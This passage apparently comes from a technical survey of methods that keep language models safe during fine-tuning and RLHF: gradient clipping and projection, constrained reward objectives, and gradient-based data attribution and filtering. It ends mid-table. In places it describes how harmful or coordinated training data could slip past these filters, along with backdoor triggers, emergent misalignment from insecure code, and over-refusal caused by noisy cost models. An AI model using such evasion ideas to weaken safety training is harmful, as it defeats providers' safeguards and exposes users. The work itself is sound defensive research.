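The experiments show that training on terse answers can weaken refusals, and that avoiding these answers helps. Because all the data was benign, they don't show that the method would remove harmful answers. A harmful answer of about 55 tokens, the average for the group near the median, could easily have an ordinary norm and be among the examples the method selects. An attacker could also lengthen a short harmful answer to lower its norm.

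Bach and colleagues argue that clipping is not enough, because the best clipping limit they tried reduced the attack success rate for Qwen only from 36.7% to 31.2%, which is no better than choosing examples at random. But they describe clipping as a limit on the size of the update, which suggests that they clipped the batch mean. If so, the result is weak evidence about per-example clipping, which also changes the update's direction.

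The selection method made training take 1.5 times as long because it computed exact gradients one example at a time. It needs only the gradient norms, so the ghost method could probably reduce the added time.

### Removing the part that conflicts with refusals

SafeGrad looks at direction instead of length. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, assume that the provider has a small set of trusted safety examples, usually harmful prompts with refusals. At each update, the method computes the mean gradient u of a batch of the customer's data and the gradient s of a batch of trusted examples. If u · s is negative, a step on the customer's data would undo some of the safety training. The method then replaces u with

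u′ = u − (u · s / ‖s‖²) s

and uses u′ + s for the update. If u = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1), for instance, then u′ = (3, 0) and the update is based on (3, 1). Simply adding u and s would give (3, 0), with no progress on safety.

SafeGrad penalises the KL divergence from the original model on the trusted examples, instead of training on the words of a refusal.

The table shows harmful scores for Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. SafeInstr is an earlier method that mixes trusted safety examples into the customer's data.

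| Harmful fraction | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Models fine-tuned with SafeGrad classified 93.7% of reviews correctly on average, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad's harmful scores were measured with a different classifier and on different models than most of Antibody's, so the results can't show which method is better.

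The projection probably accounts for only part of the protection. Even when all the customer's data was harmful, the cosine similarity between u and s was only −0.16, and removing the conflicting part of such a gradient leaves 98.7% of its length. When 20% of the data was harmful, the harmful score was 32.7% for SafeInstr, 11.7% for SafeGrad with an ordinary refusal loss, and 4.4% for the full method. The drop from 11.7% to 4.4% comes from the KL loss. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% may come from the projection, but SafeGrad also uses a batch of trusted examples at every update, which gives them more influence than mixing 100 of them into the data.

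Because u is an average, benign examples can hide a conflict caused by harmful ones. The similarity was 0.02 for benign data and −0.05 when 25% of the data was harmful. If it falls steadily between these points, it reaches zero at a harmful fraction of about 7%. Below that, a typical batch would show no conflict, and the method would add u to s without removing anything. This could explain why SafeGrad did no better than SafeInstr at 5%. Small batches help because some contain a much larger harmful fraction than the whole dataset. Yi and colleagues used batches of ten.

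Applying the projection to each example's gradient before averaging would avoid the dilution, but it would require computing an inner product with s for every example. The individual similarities may also be so small that chance determines many of their signs.

The trusted set can be small. The harmful score was 3.5% with 20 examples and 3.9% with 100. But Yi and colleagues found that the method used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of processor memory, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 14.4 for SafeGrad with the refusal loss.

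### Requiring parts of a batch to agree

An earlier method, developed for image classifiers and without a safety purpose, needs no trusted examples. Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, divide each batch into sub-batches, as large training runs already do to share work among processors. They start with the gradient of one random sub-batch and add each of the other gradients only if its cosine similarity to the running sum is high enough, typically at least 0.03. If no other gradient qualifies, they skip the update.

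The filter is meant to keep the model from memorising wrong labels. When 60% of the training labels were wrong, it raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 20% to 39%. It made almost no difference when the training labels were correct. On a dataset with human labelling errors, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 61.4% with sub-batches of 100 images. The benefit shrank as the sub-batches grew, because averaging within each one hid the disagreement.

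Coordinated harmful examples can pass an agreement filter because their gradients point in similar directions, unlike those of random errors. Suppose two sub-batches each have 31 benign gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions and one harmful gradient of length 10, and the two harmful gradients point the same way. The sub-batches have a similarity of 100/131, or 0.76, so the filter accepts them. Two sub-batches with only benign gradients would have a similarity near zero, so the filter would reject them. Real benign gradients have more in common than this, but the filter could still accept a coordinated attack more readily than the customer's ordinary data.

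### Length, direction or reluctance

Gradient length is the least reliable sign of harm, because it depends on how developers trained the model as well as on the data. Harmful examples produce relatively large gradients after ordinary safety training, but Nguyen and colleagues found that they produce smaller gradients than benign examples after Antibody's preparation. For a model prepared this way, a filter that removes the examples with the largest gradients would remove mostly benign ones.

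Reluctance, meaning a high probability of refusal compared with the training response, is a more direct sign of openly harmful requests. It still worked when Nguyen and colleagues added examples from PureBad, which differed from the harmful data used in the preparation. After fine-tuning, most of the harmful examples had negative scores, while the scores of benign examples stayed positive. But reluctance can only detect requests that the model tends to refuse. A model would not normally refuse to continue a list of numbers, so data that carries a subliminal trait would probably get its full weight. Indirectly worded harmful requests could also be missed if the model tends to answer them.

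A gradient's direction could reveal harm in text that looks innocent, as it did for insecure code in Reddy and colleagues' experiments, but only for the behaviour that the comparison examples represent. SafeGrad's refusals contain no backdoor trigger, so training that links a trigger to compliance may barely conflict with them. A provider could add trusted examples for other behaviours, but not for a trigger it doesn't know about.

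Clipping with noise doesn't depend on recognising harm, so it is the only one of these methods with a guarantee against a single unfamiliar example. It is weak against a large number of ordinary-looking examples that push the model in the same direction. A provider could combine it with Antibody's weights by clipping each gradient and then multiplying it by the weight, so that a harmful example that escapes one limit is still subject to the other. The weights would have to stay below a fixed maximum for the privacy guarantee to hold, and the usual privacy calculation would need changing because each weight depends on the whole batch.

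A provider can also plant harmful examples, like those used to test filters, to learn which signs of harm work for a particular model. For each example, it can record the gradient norm, the similarity to trusted refusals and Antibody's score. It should repeat these measurements during training because, once the model begins to learn the harmful examples, their gradients may shrink and the model may become less likely to refuse.

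## Setting a safety limit in reinforcement learning: on average or for every response

The methods described so far work on text that exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses it trains on, so a developer can't screen them in advance and has to build a safety limit into the training objective. The limit can apply to the average across responses or to every response.

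### A reward model, a cost model and a limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and training then makes the language model more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly. With only one reward, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against safety whenever a user asks for something dangerous.

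In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model's output should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

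If R(x, y) and C(x, y) are the reward and cost of response y to prompt x, the original goal was to

maximise E[R(x, y)], with C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response

Dai and colleagues considered this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, because it requires a guarantee about every response the model could write. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, and training samples only a few. They replaced the limit on each response with one on the average:

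maximise E[R(x, y)], with E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

where d sets how strict the limit is. Software can estimate the average cost from a batch of responses, just as it estimates the average reward. Each response counts once, whatever its length.

Training then scores each response as R − λC. The weight λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the experiments, adjusting λ this way worked better than any of seven fixed weights. After three rounds of training, with new attack prompts added before the second and third, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

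### Safety compensation

A limit on average harm lets very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives two responses with harm scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe.

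With the score R − λC, lowering the cost of the first response from −10 to −15 earns the same bonus, 5λ, as lowering the second from +5 to 0, even though only the second change makes an unsafe response safe. Because the average cost is already below the limit, λ also falls, which weakens the pressure to change either response.

To test this, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B, a small open model, already had an average cost below zero although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF didn't make the model any safer. They also tried prompts with average costs near zero and above zero, and ran each test five times. At the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in a batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with their own method, RePO.

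### Penalising each violation

RePO replaces the cost with max(C, 0), which is zero for a safe response and equal to the cost for an unsafe one. This quantity is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero for every response. The original limit on each response is therefore equivalent to

E[max(C(x, y), 0)] = 0

which is an average that training can estimate. In the example, the two values are 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 violates the limit. Each update then works as follows:

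1. The model writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score it.
2. The software puts responses with a cost of zero or less in the safe part and the others in the unsafe part.
3. In the safe part, the objective is the reward alone.
4. In the unsafe part, it is (reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ).
5. The software adds up both parts, divides by the batch size and updates the model.
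6. It then raises λ in proportion to the batch average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed cap.

A safe response thus earns nothing for becoming even safer. Unlike in Safe RLHF, λ never falls.

The table shows the results for two models. SACPO also sets its safety limit on average, and it trains directly on preference data. The cost model scored responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o judged responses to a mostly different set.

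| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
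| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, safe responses compensate for unsafe ones. The model's average cost is well below zero, but the cost model rates 23% of its responses unsafe. RePO cut this share to less than 9%. Some unsafe responses remain because, with a finite λ, a higher reward can still outweigh some violations.

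GPT-4o's verdicts are better evidence than the cost model's scores, since the cost model was also used in training. Some of RePO's gain over Safe RLHF may come from other differences, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of max(C, 0) alone. For the Llama model, they used a learning rate two and a half times as high with RePO. For Alpaca, they compared RePO with an already released Safe RLHF model instead of training their own.

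### Confidence bounds and limits on the worst responses

A limit on the average has a second weakness, which is that the average comes from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two steps. During training, their method, HC-RLHF, requires

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

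where τ is the limit and K depends on the sample sizes and the desired confidence. After training, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost from prompts it has held back. If the bound is above τ, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

In HC-RLHF, the developer chooses δ, the probability of accepting a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. With δ at 10%, none of 30 trials produced such a model. By itself, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. In one run at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

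The guarantee assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and it still concerns the average. Suppose half of a model's responses cost −10 and half cost +5. The standard deviation is 7.5, so with 4,000 test prompts and δ at 10%, the upper bound is

−2.5 + 1.28 · 7.5/√4,000 = −2.35

If τ is 0, the model passes the final test easily even though half of its responses are unsafe. Also, a cost of zero may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons. Adding the same constant to every cost would not change any comparison.

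Another option is to limit the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort the costs of the trained model and of a reference model, then compare them at equal ranks. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of the trained model's responses do not exceed, and Q_ref(q) is the same for the reference model, their method, RAD, requires

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

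The weights w(q) determine which ranks matter. One choice, called CVaR, counts only the worst tenth of responses. Equal weights count all of them.

With equal weights, a model can also meet this limit by improving some responses while others get worse. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of +5, while the trained model's costs are −25 and +15. The safer half improves by 20, which contributes 10 to the integral, and the deterioration in the other half counts as zero. The model therefore meets the limit of κ = 10 used in the experiments, although its unsafe responses have become worse. The paper's guarantee of lower risk depends on such deteriorations disappearing, and the paper reports that they typically almost do by the end of training. With CVaR weights, the model would not meet the limit, because the worst tenth of its responses has not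 improved.

In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated 97% of responses safe with CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF and 92% with equal weights. Compared with Safe RLHF, CVaR weights lowered the cost of the worst tenth of responses, but raised the average cost and made responses less helpful. Weights that rise exponentially towards the worst responses made 96% of responses safe by the same measure, without this loss of helpfulness.

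The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of attack prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. With exponential weights, the figures were 28.0% and 19.9%.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the plain average limit, but applies it without retraining the model. In one version, the model writes several responses and the software picks the one with the highest R − λC, with λ chosen to meet a limit on average cost.

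### Is a limit on every response brittle?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against enforcing the limit on each sample. In their view, this would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their own method, CS-RLHF, subtracts a penalty of

λ · max(E[C] − d, 0)

where d is now the limit itself and λ is fixed. In training, the penalty applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds d. With a limit of zero, the batch with costs of −10 and +5 would therefore get no penalty.

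The objection does not fully apply to RePO, which averages the violations instead of training against the largest one. In a batch of 128, a single outlier response has a weight of only 1/128 in the objective. CS-RLHF itself penalises individual responses when it selects the best of ten candidates after training. In a test on 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe.

A better reason to call a limit on each response brittle is that errors in the cost model no longer cancel out. Suppose every response has a true cost of −1, and the cost model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average measured cost is still −1, but about 16% of responses have a measured cost above zero, and the average of max(C, 0) is 0.083. So RePO's λ would keep rising to its cap even though every response is safe.

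An error in the measured cost can also change the objective abruptly when the cost is near zero. In the Alpaca experiment, λ was capped at 15. When λ is at that cap, a response whose measured cost moves from just below zero to just above it loses 15/16 of its weight on helpfulness.

How much this matters depends on the cost model's error rate. Dai and colleagues report that a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of responses correctly. Pandit and colleagues report an accuracy of only 57.8% for the Safe RLHF cost model, which caught all 534 unsafe responses in their test but also marked 422 of 466 safe ones as unsafe. They don't explain the discrepancy, which could come from a different model version or threshold. Their own cost model, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, wrongly flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

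The table applies these error rates to a batch of 128 responses, 10% of which are unsafe. The first row assumes 86% accuracy on both safe and unsafe responses.

| Cost model | Unsafe responses in the unsafe part | Safe responses in the unsafe part | Share of that part that is really unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% accurate | 11.0 | 16.1 | 41% |
| Safe RLHF's, as tested by Pandit and colleagues | 12.8 | 104.3 | 11% |
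| CS-RLHF's | 12.6 | 5.4 | 70% |

Even with the 86% accurate model, most of the responses that RePO penalises would be safe. If many of them only mention a sensitive subject, training could teach the language model to refuse harmless questions about it. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF cost model rated a reply unsafe even though it declined to explain lock picking.

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers found that the CS-RLHF model correctly answered 225 of the harmless prompts and refused 191 of the harmful ones, while the Safe RLHF model answered 221 and refused 179. Both methods apply the safety limit on average, so we can't tell from these results whether a limit on each response would cause more refusals. RePO did not reduce the average reward, but it was tested mostly on harmful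 or sensitive prompts, so it could still have made the model refuse ordinary questions more often.

Average limits can suppress useful answers as well. When Pandit and colleagues set λ to 30, all responses moved into the safe region, but the model lost many helpful ones. Improving the cost model increased safety more than changing the penalty did. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 attack prompts, human reviewers judged 57.0% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe. Replacing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, replacing only the cost model raised it to 71.0%, and replacing both raised it to 91.5%.

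The case for an average limit is therefore strongest when the cost model is inaccurate, but such a limit can leave many responses unsafe even when the costs are exactly right. A developer can make a limit on each response less sensitive to errors by allowing a margin. In the example with a true cost of −1, penalising only the amount by which a cost exceeds 1 would reduce the false penalty from 0.083 to 0.0085, but mild violations would also go unpenalised.

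### What to report for each batch

Suppose a batch contains 128 responses in three categories, with the following costs.

| Category | Responses | Costs | Average cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 80 | All −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Privacy | 32 | 28 at −5, 4 at +2 | −4.1 | 4 (12.5%) |
| Weapons | 16 | 8 at −5, 8 at +12 | +3.5 | 8 (50%) |
| Whole batch | 128 | | −6.8 | 12 (9.4%) |

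The average would also be −6.8 if every response had a cost of −6.8, and then none would be unsafe. If the cost of the general advice improved from −10 to −15, the average would fall to −10, but there would still be 12 violations.

A useful report on this batch would contain:

- the average cost, −6.8;
- the number of violations, 12 of 128;
- the average of max(C, 0), which is 0.81 and also reflects how serious the violations are;
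- the highest cost, 12, and the average of the 13 highest costs, 7.6;
- the number of violations in each category.

An overall safety figure, like a filter's overall miss rate, can hide poor results in one category. GPT-4o judged the Alpaca model trained with RePO safe on 72% of all prompts but only 49% of those about physical safety, such as a request for reasons to hold soda in the mouth for an hour. On JailbreakBench, the Safe RLHF model failed on 43% of prompts overall, but its failure rate ranged from 10% for economic harm to 60% for malware and hacking.

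Counts from one batch are small, so a developer should also add them up over many batches. Zero violations among 16 weapons responses would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 17%. All these figures come from the cost model, so people should also read the responses with the highest costs to find false alarms, and a random sample of those rated safe to find missed violations.

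## Tracing unsafe behaviour to training examples

When a trained model complies with a dangerous request, its developer may want to know which training examples are responsible. Data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a behaviour. The developer can then remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain. A developer who already has samples of the behaviour to avoid can also use these scores to filter the data before training.

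### The influence function

The most direct way to test a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the change from the finished model alone. The derivation here follows *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. Training minimises the average loss over N examples. If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises this instead:

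(1/N) Σ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The gradient is zero at the minimum, so

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zⱼ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the minimum moves:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Now let q be a harmful answer that the developer wants to explain. By the chain rule, its loss changes at the rate −I(z, q), where

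I(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the influence score. If it is positive, giving z more weight makes the harmful answer more probable. Every example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N, which raises the loss on the harmful answer by about I(z, q)/N.

The score therefore measures only the effect of slightly changing one example's weight in the training loss, for a model at a minimum of that loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models rarely reach a minimum in training. The models' Hessians also often lack a usable inverse. The usual fixes, such as adding a constant to the diagonal, make the calculation possible but shift the result away from the effect of removing an example.

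### An example with two parameters

Suppose the harmful answer has the gradient (1, 1), and two training examples have the gradients A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 1). The average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so H is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and its inverse is diagonal with entries 1/4 and 1.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with the harmful gradient | 2 | 1 |
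| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Influence score | 0.5 | 1 |

A has the higher inner product, B has the higher influence score, and the two tie on cosine similarity. A has the larger gradient, but the rest of the data strongly constrains the first parameter, so removing A would change the model less. With 1,000 examples, removing A raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.0005, and removing B raises it by about 0.001.

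### Cheaper scores

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it. EK-FAC, a common approximation, uses a much simpler matrix for each layer and fits these matrices with extra passes over the training data.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the Hessian altogether. A training step of size η on example z lowers the loss on q by about

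η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

and TracIn adds up these products over several saved versions of the model. Many later methods use a single version and replace the inner product with cosine similarity, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

The remaining cost is computing and storing a gradient for every example. One method, LESS, uses only the gradients of LoRA matrices. LoRIF (2026) starts by projecting each layer's gradient with two small random matrices, which usually gives a matrix of 32 by 32 numbers. It then finds two vectors u and v, with 32 numbers each, whose outer product comes closest to that matrix. This reduces the storage per layer from 1,024 numbers to 64. The inner product of two compressed gradients is

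Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

summed over layers. LoRIF also applies an approximate Hessian correction, and its developers have used it on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared several methods on 10,000 conversations, 66 of them toxic. The target model was Pythia-1B. Each method ranked the conversations by their similarity to a separate set of toxic examples. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one here.

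| Method | What it compares | AUPRC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 0.292 | – |
| RepSim | The model's activations | 0.404 | 230 |
| Semantic | Embeddings from a separate text model | 0.544 | 126 |
| GradSim | Gradients | 0.631 | 1,373 |
| LESS | LoRA gradients | 0.659 | 4,801 |
| DataInf | LoRA gradients with a Hessian correction | 0.152 | 5,037 |
| Influcoder | Embeddings trained to imitate gradient similarity | 0.646 | 126, plus 247 for setup |

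DataInf did far worse than the methods without a Hessian correction, so a poor approximation of the Hessian can be worse than none. Influcoder was almost as accurate as LESS in under a tenth of the time, but Kachler and colleagues warn that it becomes much less accurate on data unlike its training examples.

### Dilution in the answer being traced

A harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words. Its gradient is a sum over tokens, so it also resembles the gradients of many harmless examples. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that this resemblance made attribution imprecise for long answers.

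One method started the trace from known harmful training examples instead of the model's answers. Llama Guard selected fewer than 200 suspicious examples from a dataset of over 40,000, and people checked them by hand. The method then ranked the whole dataset by gradient similarity to the examples confirmed as harmful.

In one test, the dataset included 97 harmful conversations from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations. With gradients from Llama-3-8B, the method's AUPRC was 52.0%, compared with 44.5% for WildGuard, the best guardrail tested. In another test, with 65 blatantly harmful responses, WildGuard scored 85.9% and the method scored 74.1%.

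The second test also shows that counting the harmful examples a method finds isn't enough to judge it. Llama Guard and the attribution method each had 57 harmful examples among their 100 highest-ranked. After Pan and colleagues removed each method's top 100 and retrained Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 50% with Llama Guard's selection and 5% with their attribution method's. Attribution may have found the examples that most affected the model's behaviour. But the test used only 20 prompts, and two training runs can differ by chance.

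Attribution can also trace harms that guardrails have no category for. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 ordinary ones in which a model guesses a person's occupation from a biography. Ranking the examples with Llama's gradients placed 61 biased ones in the top 100, compared with 67 for Gemma's gradients and 50 for a text-embedding model. They measured bias as the difference between how often the model recognised male and female physicians as physicians. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced this difference from 0.08 to 0.02 in Gemma, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 in Llama.

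### Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

In these tests, a careful reader could recognise most of the examples responsible, but unsafe behaviour can also come from examples that look harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that models refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions.

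*What's in Your Safe Data?* (2024), by He, Xia and Henderson, asked which of these ordinary examples do the damage. It introduced the idea of ranking data by how close its gradients are to harmful and safe ones. The researchers paired harmful requests with harmful answers and the same requests with refusals. If g(z) is an example's gradient, and g_harm and g_safe are the mean gradients of the two reference sets, the score is

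g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

The subtraction removes some of what the two sets have in common, such as the subject of the requests. The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of each response. Reddy and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. None of the selected examples had harmful content, and many were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

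*DataShield* offers an explanation for this. It compared the activations of Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning on ordinary data. The fine-tuned model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more inclined to comply with both.

A few bad examples account for only part of the damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning one model on ordinary data raised its attack success rate from 0% to 83%. When fine-tuning avoided the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, the rate rose only to 54.2%. The remaining increase seems to come from the general drift that ordinary fine-tuning causes.

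### Filtering almost a million examples

Reddy and colleagues turned this kind of ranking into a filter for Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, simplifies LoRIF in two ways:

- It drops the Hessian correction, because a filter needs only a ranking and not an estimate of each example's effect.
- It computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. The backward pass starts at the output, so it can stop there.

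To choose the number of blocks, the researchers tested how well gradient similarity predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUC (the same measure as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and more blocks added little. These figures are modest, so individual scores are noisy.

The filter works as follows:

1. Compute a compressed gradient for every example with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. This took about an hour on eight H100 processors.
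2. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset, and group similar ones into clusters.
3. Score each Tulu example by its similarity to the nearest cluster.
4. Remove the 20% with the highest scores.

Reddy and colleagues call the result SafeTulu. They fine-tuned four models on it and on several alternatives, three times each. Every filter removed 20% of the data. The table gives average attack success rates. GCG appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. ActorBreaker works towards the request over several turns, using innocent-looking questions.

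| Model | Attack | No filter | Random | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GCG | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ActorBreaker | 43.0% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GCG | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ActorBreaker | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Olmo-2-1B | GCG | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
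| Olmo-2-1B | ActorBreaker | 47.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ActorBreaker | 41.7% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 37.7% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate in every row, even though the gradients came from a smaller model than any of the four. Its models performed about as well on ordinary tasks as those trained on all the data, and they didn't refuse noticeably more harmless requests. But they are still far from safe. The 22% reduction the paper highlights is relative, and is 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. Against ActorBreaker, the reductions were between 3 and 7 points.

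The comparison with the language-model judge is less informative than it looks. The judge scored each example from 0 (safe) to 5, and a random draw decided between examples tied at the cut-off. In seven of the dataset's subsets, including all three main maths subsets, the judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each. Such uniform rates suggest that nearly every example there scored 0 and that the random draw picked most of those removed. If so, only about 5% of the whole dataset scored above 0, and roughly three quarters of what the judge removed was chosen at random.

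A test with different removal rates supports this. For Llama-3.2-1B, the judge's lowest GCG success rate was 35.0%, when it removed 10% of the data. Gradient filtering's lowest was 30.3%, at 20%. The gap between the two methods at their best is therefore about half the gap in the table. When gradient filtering removed 40% of the data, the success rate was 39.0%, no better than with no filter, perhaps because it had removed too many of the refusals that keep the model safe. Even at 20%, it removed about two fifths of the examples in two subsets designed to teach safe behaviour, including some short refusals.

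### What the gradient filter removed

Gradient filtering removed 7.9% of one maths subset, NuminaMath, but 17.2% and 19.4% of two others that looked similar. To find out why, Reddy and colleagues compared the words in removed and retained examples. In NuminaMath, Python error messages were 1.71 times as common in the removed examples as in the retained ones. These messages usually came from a failed attempt to run code, which the response then corrected. In other subsets, the filter tended to remove requests to write a simple Python function and arithmetic word problems, and to keep algebra and calculus.

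Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. One subset of coding examples doesn't fit this explanation well, because the filter tended to remove general discussions of software design from it and keep responses with working code. The researchers stress that these patterns are only suggestive. Removing just the examples with Python errors and retraining would be a simple test, but they haven't reported doing this.

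### Emergent misalignment

Harm from training on insecure code is harder to trace, because it appears in subjects unrelated to the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that this effect did not occur when models were trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

Reddy and colleagues separated insecure from secure code with AUCs of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, using models already misaligned by training on insecure code. Before that training, the same models gave AUCs of 0.552 and 0.431, close to chance. A developer screening data has only the original model, so this method would have given almost no warning. It is more useful for investigating a model that already misbehaves.

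The scores also depend on which harmful answers are used for comparison. When the misaligned Mistral model computed the gradients of harmful answers written by Qwen, the AUC was still 0.832. When Qwen computed the gradients of Mistral's answers, the AUC fell to 0.247. The secure examples then scored higher than the insecure ones about three quarters of the time, so a filter based on these scores would have removed mostly the wrong examples.

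### Activations and parameter changes

*DataShield* uses activations rather than gradients to estimate what an example would do to a model. It builds a compliance vector the same way as a persona vector, from 100 harmful requests that each have a harmful answer and a refusal. An example's score is again the projection difference between its response and the model's own.

Computing this exactly would require the model to generate a response to every prompt, so *DataShield* approximates it with the activation at the last token of the prompt. It also selects the layer where compliance and refusal are easiest to tell apart.

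A good test of such a ranking is to train on each end. If the scores measure risk to safety, the highest-ranked examples should make a model less safe than random examples do, and the lowest-ranked should leave it safer than random examples do. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from Dolly. The rate was 12.75% before fine-tuning and 37.00% after fine-tuning on random examples.

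| Ranking | Highest-risk 1,000 | Lowest-risk 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
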